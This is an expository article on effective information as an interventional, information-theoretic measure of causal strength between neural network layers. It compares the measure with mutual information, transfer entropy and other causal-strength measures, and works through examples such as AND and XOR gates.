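# Effective information as a measure of causal strength in neural network layers

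## Mutual information, interventions and network layers

Effective information (EI) is an information-theoretic measure of causal strength. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the state of a cause reduces uncertainty about its effect when an experimenter sets the cause at random, with every possible state equally likely. Neuroscientists devised it in the early 2000s to study how parts of a brain influence one another. Researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, where the cause is one layer of units and the effect is the next.

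In that setting, the measure quantifies only how much one layer determines the next, regardless of the data. The usual informational statistics mix the effect of the connections with the effect of the data. For some set of images, two layers may show little statistical dependence simply because the first layer hardly varies, however strong the connections are. A different set of images then gives a different figure, although no weight has changed.

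In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) raised this objection to the information bottleneck approach, which tracks how much a layer's activity reveals about the input on a given data set. A network that generalises well handles inputs it was not trained on, including inputs from data sets that do not yet exist. They argued that an explanation of generalisation should therefore look for what stays the same when the data change. In a trained network, that is the mechanism, meaning how each layer responds to each possible state of the previous layer. EI still depends on the training data, which shaped the mechanism, but once training has stopped, a new data set changes neither the mechanism nor its EI.

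### A layer as a channel

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from layer to layer. Each unit takes the activations x₁, x₂, … of the units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together (often with a constant, the bias) and applies an activation function f to the sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The sigmoid function, for instance, maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, while the rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged.

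Information theory describes a rule of this kind as a channel, which consists of a set of input states, a set of output states, and the probability of each output given each input. The transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each input state and one column for each output state, and every row sums to 1. Activations are continuous, so Marrow and colleagues divide the range of each unit into equal bins and treat each bin as a state. The matrix soon becomes large. For example, five units with eight bins each have 8⁵ = 32,768 joint states. An ordinary network layer is deterministic, but a row of the binned matrix can still have nonzero probabilities in several columns, because two activations from the same input bin may land in different output bins.

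A layer with two binary input units and one binary output unit illustrates the definitions. Both weights are 1, and the output unit turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on.

| State of the two inputs | Probability that the output is off | Probability that the output is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

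Entropy measures the uncertainty of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) illustrates entropy with a fair coin, which has 1 bit, and a fair die, which has about 2.59 bits. A loaded die has less than a fair one. The entropy of a variable with n states is at most log₂ n, and only the uniform distribution reaches this maximum. The literature therefore also calls the uniform distribution the maximum-entropy distribution and writes it Hmax. The two inputs of the small layer have 2 bits of entropy when all four joint states are equally likely.

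Mutual information is the part of one variable's uncertainty that disappears once the other variable is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that Y still has once X is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so by itself it does not show which variable acts on which. It also depends on both the transition matrix and the distribution of the inputs, so the same layer can have different mutual information on different data sets. If the second input unit never turns on in a data set, the output never turns on either, and the mutual information is zero. If the two input units always agree and are both on half of the time, the output is also on half of the time and the input fully determines it, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

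One way to remove the dependence on data is to search for the input distribution that makes the mutual information as large as it can be. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this maximum the channel capacity:

C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

The small layer has a capacity of 1 bit, because a binary output cannot carry more and the second data set already achieves it. Capacity and EI both depend only on the transition matrix, but capacity uses the input distribution that maximises mutual information, while EI uses one fixed in advance. EI therefore cannot exceed capacity and may be lower.

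The last tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance it generally changes when P and Q trade places.

### Setting a layer from outside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x from outside, which overrides whatever normally determines the variable and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. In a hidden layer, two units that respond to the same image feature rise and fall together as the network processes data, because earlier layers drive both. An experimenter can overwrite their activations to turn one on and keep the other off, then measure the next layer's response. Understood this way, the entries of a transition matrix are probabilities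 of the form P(y | do(x)), as Comolatti and Hoel (2025) state explicitly in *Consilience in Causation*.

A single do-operation tests only one state, so Marrow and colleagues describe a whole layer using an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible do(x). Applying it to the layer's input side produces an effect distribution on the output side, which is the overall frequency of each output state across all the interventions. For EI the intervention distribution is uniform. In a layer with several units, the experimenter randomises all of them simultaneously and independently, so that every joint state is equally likely. This cuts the layer off from its own causes, so any information that then appears downstream must come from the layer itself.

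With X for the first layer and Y for the next, the definition is

EI = I(X;Y) under do(X uniform)

An equivalent form works state by state. Let n be the number of input states and let E(y) be the effect distribution, the average of P(y | do(x)) over all n of them. Then

EI = (1/n) Σ D( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ E )

The equivalence follows from the definition of mutual information, which is the average, over inputs x and outputs y, of log₂ [P(y|x) / P(y)]. For a fixed x, averaging this logarithm over the outputs gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the row for x and the overall distribution of outputs. Averaging over the inputs then weights each divergence by 1/n, because the inputs are uniform.

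In the small layer, a uniform input turns the output on a quarter of the time, which gives H(Y) ≈ 0.811 bits. The input determines the output, so EI is also 0.811 bits. The second formula gives the same value. For each of the three input states that leave the output off, the output distribution diverges from the effect distribution by log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. For the state with both inputs on, it diverges by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the mean of the four divergences is 0.811 bits. EI therefore lies between the 0 bits and 1 bit of mutual information that the two data sets produced, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information measured on data.

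The state-by-state form also shows what determines EI. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, calls the divergence for a single state its effect information, the difference that the state makes to what follows. If every input state leads to the same output, or if every input state spreads its effects evenly over all the outputs, no state makes a difference and EI is zero. EI reaches its maximum, log₂ n, only when each state reliably leads to an outcome that no other state produces. This maximum increases with the number of available states, n. A light switch that perfectly controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 positions that perfectly controls 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits, although both are equally reliable.

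Mutual information is symmetric for any fixed joint distribution, but effective information (EI) depends on direction because it is measured under an intervention. Randomising X and randomising Y are different experiments and can give different values. In a feedforward network, adding noise to a later layer does not affect an earlier one, so the EI from the later layer to the earlier one is zero.

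### From brains to network layers

Hoel traces effective information to work by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2001. Tononi and Sporns gave an early full account in *Measuring information integration* (2003). They wanted to quantify how far a distributed network such as the brain integrates information. Their procedure splits a set of elements into two parts, A and B, injects maximal entropy into the connections that leave A, and measures the entropy of the resulting states of B. A may influence B directly or through the rest of the system.

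Tononi's article of the following year defines EI(A→B) as MI(Aᴴᵐᵃˣ; B), where MI is mutual information and the superscript marks the replacement of A's elements by independent noise sources. Because B cannot affect the noise, any information the two parts share must be due to A. EI cannot exceed the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is smaller. It is high when connections are strong and specialised, so that different outputs from A produce different firing patterns in B. Tononi used EI to define Φ, which depends on the EI across a system's weakest internal division, and proposed that consciousness corresponds to the capacity Φ measures. The definition of EI does not depend on that proposal.

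Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, later extended effective information (EI) to discrete systems and made integrated information depend on the system's current state. They also found that systems with nearly identical surface activity can differ substantially in integrated information, because activity does not always reflect causal architecture. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, then applied EI to a whole system and its next state. They perturbed small networks of logic gates into each of the n possible states with probability 1/n, and showed that the average effect information equals the mutual information between causes and effects. They compared detailed and coarse descriptions of the same system and found that the coarse description sometimes had higher EI, which they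 called causal emergence. Walker (2016), in *Perspective on Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, accepted this as a proof of concept but thought it unclear whether science would settle on this formalism.

The 2020 study returned to two separate sets of elements, now a layer and its successor, so it is closer to the original 2003 design than to the whole-system version. Marrow and colleagues tracked EI while training small classifiers and found that it changed most when the error was falling fastest. *Flickering Emergences*, a paper on information-theoretic approaches to emergence, describes the flat distribution over past states as a statistical approximation of an experimental intervention. That description fits a system known only from recordings. Artificial networks suit the measure better than brains in this respect, because researchers can carry out the intervention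 itself by overwriting the activations.

"Effective information" has another meaning in machine learning. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) defines "effective information in the activations" as the information about an input that remains after a hypothetical perturbation of the weights.

Philosophers of biology arrived at nearly the same quantity as EI through a dispute about genes. Many factors contribute to making an RNA molecule, including the DNA sequence and the enzyme RNA polymerase, and philosophers disagree about whether DNA is a special kind of cause or just one among many. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) reviews the answers. Kenneth Waters argued that DNA is causally specific because many different changes in its sequence produce many different changes in the RNA, whereas changes to the polymerase mostly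 slow or stop the process. James Woodward compared the contrast to a radio, whose tuning dial selects among many stations while its on/off switch only determines whether any station plays. On his account, a cause is more specific the closer its states come to matching the states of its effect one-to-one.

Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, quantified this idea as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting states of its effect. Comolatti and Hoel regard this measure as a rediscovery of EI without reference to the earlier work. The formula is the same, but Griffiths and colleagues showed that a cause's specificity has no definite value without a probability distribution over its states, whereas EI is defined with a uniform one. EI is therefore causal specificity calculated with that distribution, and any doubt about choosing it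 also applies to EI.

Ferreira Ruiz also objects that specificity combines two components that do not entail each other. She calls them connectedness and repertoire, which are roughly how closely the states of cause and effect correspond and how many states there are. EI combines them too, so a perfect light switch scores 1 bit, and so does a dial with 256 positions whose only effect is to turn a bulb on once it passes the halfway mark.

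## Why randomising inputs separates cause from correlation

When an experimenter makes every joint state of a layer equally likely, the units stop taking their values from earlier layers, and every state counts equally in the average. Marrow and colleagues argue that the resulting measure is causal because the injected noise must have caused every bit that the two layers share, whereas standard mutual information measures correlation. This argument depends on where the values come from and would hold even if the states were not equally likely.

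A clinical trial can give the drug to two thirds of its patients and still be randomised, provided that the assignment doesn't depend on anything else about them. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) compare the procedure to randomisation in experiments, using the example of a vaccine that older people request more often and that works less often for them. To isolate the vaccine's effect, they imagine distributing it at random, regardless of people's age or whether they want it, while keeping the fraction of people vaccinated the same.

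### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose an output unit Y copies an input unit X₁. A second input unit, X₂, has no connection to Y, but in the data it always equals X₁ because an earlier unit drives both. Each value occurs half the time.

On these data I(X₂;Y) is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary output, although X₂ has no effect on Y. Conditional mutual information also fails to identify the cause. I(X₁;Y|X₂) measures how much information X₁ provides about Y once X₂ is known. Here it is 0 because X₂ alone predicts Y perfectly, even though X₁ is the only cause.

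Setting the two inputs independently gives the right answer, with or without equal probabilities:

| Inputs | X₁ and Y (bits) | X₂ and Y (bits) | X₁ and Y, given X₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: X₂ always equals X₁, 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervention: independent, 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intervention: independent, 90/10 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Intervention: both set to the same value, 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

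If each input takes one value 90% of the time and the other 10%, X₁ has only 0.469 bits of entropy, so the measured information falls, but X₁ is still the cause and X₂ is still irrelevant. An experimenter who always sets both units to the same value reproduces the misleading figures from the original data, even though each unit is uniformly distributed and the experimenter sets every value. The experimenter has to set the two inputs independently of each other to separate their effects.

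The argument holds generally. Let Y depend on an input X and on everything else that reaches it, R, which includes the other inputs and any noise. If the experimenter draws X independently of R, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(r) P(y | x, r), summed over all r

If the mechanism ignores X, the right-hand side is the same for every x, and X shares no information with Y. A positive value therefore means that X affects Y. The distribution q from which the experimenter draws X enters only as a set of weights:

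I(X;Y) = Σ q(x) D( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ E_q )

Here E_q is the average distribution of Y under q. No term in the sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if all the states with positive weight lead to the same distribution of outputs. As long as q gives every state a positive probability and the other inputs are treated the same way, changing q can change the amount of information but not whether it is zero.

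EI uses a uniform distribution over the joint input states, which also makes the inputs independent. If all four joint states of two binary units have probability 1/4, each unit is on half the time regardless of the other's state. Inputs can also be independent without being uniform, as in the 90/10 example.

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources carry about a target into a redundant part that either source supplies, a unique part for each source, and a synergistic part that requires both. In *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that any intervention that makes the sources independent removes the redundant part. In the copying example, the whole bit is redundant in the data and becomes unique to X₁ after independent randomisation. The paper's framework uses maximum-entropy interventions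 throughout, but this result assumes only that the sources are independent.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, build the separation of cause from correlation into their definitions. Their "intervention protocol" is any distribution from which an experimenter draws the values to impose on X, and their causal entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains under that protocol. They illustrate the problem with an ice-cream shop. Warm weather increases both sales and the number of people in shorts, while advertising increases sales independently. In their model, the mutual information with sales is 0.56 bits for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising. An owner who relied on mutual information would therefore try to change what people wear, which would have no effect on sales.

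### Units that share causes

Hidden layers reproduce the ice-cream problem on a large scale, because every unit in a layer computes its value from the same earlier activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a compact notation for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) represents a small feedforward network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each state how one variable depends on its direct causes:

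H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

In this notation, a do-operation on a unit of H₂ replaces that unit's part of f₂ and leaves f₃ alone.

Suppose two units in H₂ detect the same vertical edge, but one has a large weight to a unit in the next layer and the other has a weight of zero. On images, both share about the same information with that unit, so mutual information doesn't show which one is connected to it. A connection can also exist without any correlation. If the two units always turn on and off together in the data and have equal weights of opposite sign, their contributions cancel, so the next unit never changes and neither shares any information with it. When an experimenter instead turns each unit on or off independently with equal probability, the weighted sum takes three values, and each unit shares 0.5 bits with it.

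*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on individual neurons reveals a causal link to all downstream neurons, which only reproduces the architecture that the network's designer already knows. It is more useful to measure how strong each connection is, but shared causes can make a weak connection look strong or a strong one look weak.

Correlational and causal rankings of a language model's neurons can differ. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five models copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They located the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information between positions in a text, and ranked the neurons within those heads in two ways. For the correlational ranking, they sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and measured how much the bin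 revealed about whether the prompt was a retrieval question or an ordinary one. For the causal ranking, they set each neuron to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The two rankings agreed on the most important neuron in only one of the five models.

This is weaker evidence about confounding than it may seem, because the correlational ranking concerns a label for the prompt, while EI concerns the activations of the next layer. Each model also had only one run. Kadir and colleagues suggest redundancy as the explanation. When several neurons carry the same signal, the others still supply it after one is removed, so a neuron can be a real cause and still rank low in the causal test.

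### Complete layers and connections around them

The case of a complete layer is different. In a plain feedforward network, the first layer L₁ contains every direct cause of the next layer L₂. Earlier layers can affect L₂ only through L₁, so no common cause can act on both layers along separate routes. Janzing and colleagues note that observing a variable and setting it lead to the same distribution of effects when the dependence comes entirely from a direct influence without a confounding common cause. Hence

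P(L₂ | L₁) = P(L₂ | do(L₁))

Mutual information on data is then an average over the same transition matrix as EI:

I(L₁;L₂) on data = Σ p(x) D( P(L₂ | do(x)) ‖ E_p )

Here p(x) is the frequency of state x in the data, and E_p is the average output distribution weighted by those frequencies. EI differs only in giving every state the weight 1/n. The small layer that turned on when both inputs were on had mutual information of 0 bits on one data set and 1 bit on the other, and its EI was 0.811 bits. All three figures describe causal influence through the same mechanism.

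Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, prove that their causal measure equals mutual information along a whole Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. The equality fails when they measure the influence of one component of a composite system on another. A plain feedforward network is a Markov chain when each state is a complete layer, but not when single units are analysed.

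The identity has two practical limits. First, data define P(L₂ | L₁) only for states that occur in the data, whereas an intervention can also produce other states. Second, the identity is exact for the activations themselves but approximate when researchers sort them into coarse bins, because the response to a bin depends on where in the bin the activations fall, which can differ between data and injected noise.

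The statement by Marrow and colleagues is therefore half right for the layers they apply it to. Every bit of information measured after the noise injection is causal. But their classifiers had plain, densely connected layers, and in such a network the mutual information between two complete adjacent layers is already causal on ordinary data. This follows from the architecture and not from the formula for mutual information, which is symmetric. The contrast between correlation and causation holds for single connections, where the other units in the layer act as confounders. For complete layers, any advantage of EI over ordinary mutual information must come from how it weights the states.

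A skip connection, which carries activations around a layer, brings confounding back even for complete layers. Suppose a binary unit in layer L₀ is on half the time. A unit in L₁ copies it, and a unit in L₂ copies it through the skip connection. The connection from L₁ to L₂ has a weight of zero. On data, I(L₁;L₂) is 1 bit because both units copy the same source. If an experimenter overwrites L₁ with noise, this has no effect on L₂, and the information is zero.

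Conditioning the mutual information between L₁ and L₂ on the source, L₀, does not make it a measure of causal strength. In a deterministic network L₀ fully determines L₁, so once L₀ is known, L₁ adds no information about L₂, and I(L₁;L₂|L₀) is zero however strong the connection from L₁ to L₂ is. Janzing and colleagues use the same graph, in which one cause acts on the effect both directly and through another cause, to show why neither ordinary nor conditional mutual information measures causal strength in general.

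Residual networks and transformers contain many such connections, because they add the output of each block to a running total that bypasses the block. If an analyst treats only the block's output as the layer, the bypass acts as a confounder. If the analyst instead treats the entire running total at a given depth as the layer, including every position in the text for a transformer, the layer contains all the direct causes of the total at the next depth. The next total then has the same distribution whether the analyst observes a value of the layer or sets the layer to that value. The analyst can also randomise L₀ and L₁ together, which includes all the direct causes of L₂ but measures their joint influence.

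### Postulates for causal strength

The agreement between mutual information and causal strength in simple cases has a formal counterpart. Janzing and colleagues set out five postulates for the strength of an arrow in a causal graph, where an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly. They do not insist that every reasonable measure must satisfy them. When each layer counts as a single variable, the EI of a complete layer in a plain feedforward network meets three of the five:

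| Postulate | Requirement | EI of a complete layer |
|---|---|---|
| P0, causal Markov condition | If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it still fits the data | Meets it |
| P1, mutual information | If the graph is only X → Y, the strength is I(X;Y) | Fails in general |
| P2, locality | The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes | Meets it |
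| P3, quantitative Markov condition | The strength is at least I(X;Y) given the other direct causes of Y | Fails in general |
| P4, heredity | If a set of arrows has zero strength, so has each subset | Meets it |

EI meets P0 because a value of zero means that every input state leads to the same distribution of outputs, so removing the connections changes nothing. It meets P2 because it is calculated from the transition matrix alone. It meets P4 because, if the joint state of the units makes no difference to the output, neither does the state of any one unit.

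The two failures come from the uniform distribution. The small layer's EI is lower than its mutual information on one of the two data sets, which violates both P1 and P3. Janzing and colleagues defend P1 by arguing that all the dependence in a lone, unconfounded pair comes from the influence of X on Y, and they prefer the distribution that occurs naturally. Marrow and colleagues would still have removed the confounding between single units if they had injected independent noise into those units with the frequencies found in the data.

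P0 also rules out some measures that do rely on interventions. The average causal effect of one binary variable on another is

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))

Suppose Z is an independent fair coin flip and Y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of X and Z, so Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Switching X from 0 to 1 reverses Y for either value of Z. But averaged over Z, Y is 1 half of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so the average causal effect is zero. A graph without the arrow from X to Y would wrongly imply that X has no effect on Y once Z is fixed.

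For a single connection, independent randomisation never produces a false cause, but it can miss a real one when the other inputs average its effect away. In the XOR example with uniform inputs, X and Y share no information, although X and Z together determine Y and share 1 bit with it. If Z is on only 10% of the time and X stays uniform, X alone shares 0.531 bits with Y. The EI of the complete layer does not miss such causes, because it includes the joint states.

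Janzing and colleagues propose a measure that handles XOR arrow by arrow. They imagine the arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end with an independent random draw that has the same distribution as X normally has. The strength is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the distribution after the cut. For two causes X and Z they prove that

strength of X → Y = I(X;Y|Z) + D( P(Y|Z) ‖ P_cut(Y|Z) )

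The first term is the conditional mutual information, and the second corrects it for dependence between the causes. In the copying example, the conditional mutual information between X₁ and Y is 0 and the correction is 1 bit, so the arrow from X₁ has a strength of 1 bit. An arrow from X₂ would have a strength of 0. Independent uniform randomisation gives the same values, but this measure uses the frequencies found in the data. The correction is 0 when the causes are independent, so conditional mutual information alone gives the correct strength in the randomised versions of the example but not in the original.

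Cutting one arrow at a time can still overlook redundant causes. Janzing and colleagues describe an error-correcting code in which several units copy one source and an output takes their majority value. With three copies, cutting any one arrow never changes the output, so each arrow has zero strength, while the three together have 1 bit. If an experimenter instead randomises the three units independently and uniformly, each shares about 0.189 bits with the output. Zero is the correct value for one arrow's contribution while the other units carry the same signal, whereas 0.189 bits measures the effect a unit can have when the others vary independently.

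### Information flow and transfer entropy

The measure that Ay and Polani call information flow is the closest relative of EI in this literature. In its simplest form, the flow from A to B is

I(A → B) = Σ p(a) D( P(B | do(a)) ‖ E_p )

where p(a) is the frequency with which A normally takes the value a, and E_p is the resulting average distribution of B. Replacing p(a) with a uniform distribution turns this into EI. A more general version first sets a third group of variables, S, by intervention, and then measures the flow from A to B at each setting. A positive flow guarantees a directed path from A to B that does not pass through S.

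Ay and Polani compare injected noise to a dye that researchers add to a river to follow the water. They warn that, unlike flows of water, flows of information are not additive, so the amount of injected noise that arrives downstream does not directly measure the information that flows in the undisturbed system. The same warning applies to EI, which measures causal influence in a layer when its inputs are randomised, not the information that flows through the undisturbed layer.

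Another of their examples compares the copying unit with a unit that copies X₁ when the two inputs agree but tosses a fair coin when they differ. The inputs never differ in the data, so the two mechanisms produce identical recordings, and no statistic of those recordings can distinguish them. But when X₂ is set by intervention, the flow from X₁ to Y is 1 bit for the copying unit and about 0.31 bits for the other. The EI of the two inputs together is 1 bit for the copying unit and 0.5 bits for the other.

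Janzing and colleagues object to information flow on two grounds that matter for networks. The flow from one input of an XOR gate can be zero if the analyst leaves the other causes alone, as can the average causal effect. The flow can also be zero when the analyst sets the other cause. If X is a copy of Z, for example, setting Z also fixes X, and a constant carries no information. A layer with a skip connection around it has the same problem, because setting L₀ determines L₁. The noise injection for EI avoids this by overwriting L₁ itself.

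Researchers who can only record a system often use transfer entropy, which measures how much one process's past helps predict another's present, beyond what the second process's own past predicts. Transfer entropy is a form of conditional mutual information and fails for the same reason. Ay and Polani describe two units that copy each other at every step and alternate between 0 and 1. Each unit's own past already predicts its next state, so the transfer entropy is zero even though each unit fully determines the other. Two unconnected units that each invert their own state would produce the same sequence. Information flow is 1 bit in the first system and 0 in the second.

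Adding errors to the copying makes the first system distinguishable in principle, but transfer entropy is still a poor measure of causal strength. By the formulas that Janzing and colleagues derive, an error rate of 10% gives a transfer entropy of about 0.21 bits and a causal strength of 0.53 bits. When the error rate drops to 1%, so that one unit controls the other more reliably, the causal strength rises to 0.92 bits but the transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, conclude that transfer entropy can overestimate flow as well as underestimate influence. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends using interventions to establish which variables are causes, and then using transfer entropy to describe the predictive information that passes along those causal channels.

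Even when measured by intervention, causal strength depends on what the intervention is allowed to change. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three authors who extend a document in turn. The second author could alter the first author's section before passing the document on, so an intervention on the second draft affects inherited text as well as new text. The second author's intrinsic contribution is only the new section. EI treats a hidden layer like the whole draft and measures everything the layer can pass on, wherever it came from. A hidden layer in a deterministic network adds no randomness of its own, so its intrinsic contribution is zero even when its EI is high.

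## Determinism and degeneracy

EI falls below its maximum when the mechanism is noisy, so that one input state can lead to several outputs, or when several input states can lead to the same output, so the output doesn't determine which input occurred. Hoel and colleagues showed that EI reflects both properties, and their contributions can be separated with a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the split

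Suppose that the input and the output have the same number of states, n, as they do when a system's state at one moment determines its state at the next. With uniform inputs, the definition of mutual information gives

EI = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The largest entropy that an output with n states can have is log₂ n. Adding and subtracting it changes nothing:

EI = [log₂ n − H(Y|X)] − [log₂ n − H(Y)]

Varley and Hoel (2022), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, name the two brackets:

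determinism = log₂ n − H(Y|X)

degeneracy = log₂ n − H(Y)

Determinism is log₂ n bits when each input state always leads to one particular output, and zero when each input state is equally likely to lead to any of the n outputs. Degeneracy depends only on how often each output occurs overall. It is zero when all outputs are equally frequent and log₂ n bits when only one output occurs.

Determinism is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the matrix's rows from U, the uniform distribution over the outputs, and degeneracy is the divergence of the effect distribution from U. Both follow from the identity D(P‖U) = log₂ n − H(P).

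Dividing each term by log₂ n gives a coefficient between 0 and 1. The difference between the coefficients is the effectiveness:

effectiveness = determinism coefficient − degeneracy coefficient

EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

Mutual information is never negative, so degeneracy can't exceed determinism. An effectiveness of 1 requires a permutation matrix, in which each state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one. Both the past and the future of such a system can be worked out from its present state. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) points out that effectiveness can be zero in two opposite ways. Determinism and degeneracy are both 1 if all states lead to the same state, and both 0 if all transitions are completely random.

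### Three four-state systems

Hoel illustrates the range with three systems that each have the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. In system M₁, each state leads to a different state with certainty. In M₃, every state leads to each of the four with probability 1/4. M₂ lies between them:

| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
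| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The determinism of M₂ comes from the entropy of its rows. The rows for 00 and 01 each have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the other two have none:

H(Y|X) = (1.585 + 1.585 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.792 bits

determinism = 2 − 0.792 = 1.208 bits, a coefficient of 0.604

The degeneracy comes from the column averages. The next state is 00, 01 or 10 with probability (1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 1/6 each, and 11 with probability (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2:

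H(Y) = 3 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + (1/2) × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.792 bits

degeneracy = 2 − 1.792 = 0.208 bits, a coefficient of 0.104

The effectiveness is therefore 0.604 − 0.104 = 0.5, and EI is 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit. This bit is whether the present state was in the pair 00 and 01 or the pair 10 and 11, which can be inferred from the next state, though which member of the pair it was cannot.

| System | H(Y\|X) | H(Y) | Determinism coefficient | Degeneracy coefficient | Effectiveness | EI |
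|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 bits |
| M₂ | 0.792 | 1.792 | 0.604 | 0.104 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| M₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

M₃ has zero degeneracy even though all its states have identical effects. Jansma and Hoel describe degeneracy as the degree of overlap in the effects of causes, which doesn't fit this case. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, describes it more exactly as a measure of convergence that is not due to noise. In another of Hoel's examples, seven of eight states lead at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Seven rows of the matrix are identical, but all eight outputs are equally frequent, so the degeneracy is zero and noise alone lowers the effectiveness to 0.18.

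Noise and degeneracy together make up the uncertainty about the cause that remains when an observer sees the effect. Since H(X|Y) = log₂ n − EI, the split gives

H(X|Y) = H(Y|X) + degeneracy

For M₂ this is 0.792 + 0.208 = 1 bit. Varley and Hoel describe degeneracy as the information lost if the system runs backwards in time. The identity shows that this description is exact only when there is no noise, because noise also makes the past harder to recover.

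### The size term

The light switch and the dial that controls 256 levels of brightness both have an effectiveness of 1, so their EI differs only because of the factor log₂ n. Factoring EI this way separates how closely causes match effects from how many states there are, which partly addresses Ferreira Ruiz's objection that specificity combines the two.

A small system can have a higher EI than a large one if its effectiveness is high enough, so a coarse description of a system can have a higher EI than a detailed one. Hoel's example has four noisy AND gates, units that usually turn on only when both their inputs are on. The detailed description has 16 states, an effectiveness of 0.29 and an EI of 1.15 bits. Grouping the gates into two pairs leaves four states, with an effectiveness of 0.78 and an EI of 1.55 bits. The smaller size reduces EI by 0.57 bits, but the higher effectiveness adds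 0.97. Most of that gain comes from determinism, whose coefficient rises from 0.34 to 0.78, while the degeneracy coefficient falls only from 0.05 to 0.006. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), a later version of the theory, drops the size term and compares descriptions by effectiveness alone.

### An AND gate

The small layer that turned on only when both inputs were on is a noiseless AND gate. It is fully deterministic, but its EI is only 0.811 bits because three of the four input states give the same output. Varley and Hoel report the same value for an OR gate, which turns on for three input states instead of one. They report 1 bit for an XOR gate, whose two outputs are equally frequent.

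The gate has four input states but only two output states, so n no longer has an obvious value. Either number can serve as the reference size:

| Reference size | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 input states | 2 bits | 1.189 bits | 0.406 | 0.811 bits |
| 2 output states | 1 bit | 0.189 bits | 0.811 | 0.811 bits |

EI is the same whether the reference is the number of input states or output states, because the reference size cancels when degeneracy is subtracted from determinism. The values of determinism and degeneracy do change, and so does the meaning of degeneracy. With the input states as the reference, the degeneracy of a noiseless gate is the uncertainty about its inputs that remains once the output is known. The AND gate is off three quarters of the time, which leaves three possible input states, so its degeneracy is (3/4) × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.189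 bits. With the output states as the reference, degeneracy measures only how unevenly the outputs occur. An XOR gate has a degeneracy of 1 bit relative to the input states and 0 relative to the output states.

The input reference can make determinism negative. If a layer has one binary input and two binary outputs that are independent and uniformly random, H(Y|X) is 2 bits, but log₂ 2 is only 1. The output reference avoids this but ignores the information lost when a wide layer feeds a narrow one. With eight bins per unit, a layer of five units has 15 bits of possible states and a layer of three has 9. If the wider layer feeds the narrower one without noise, degeneracy is at least 6 bits under the input reference, whatever the weights, but can be zero under the output reference. Coefficients from layers of different shapes are therefore comparable only if they all use the same reference.

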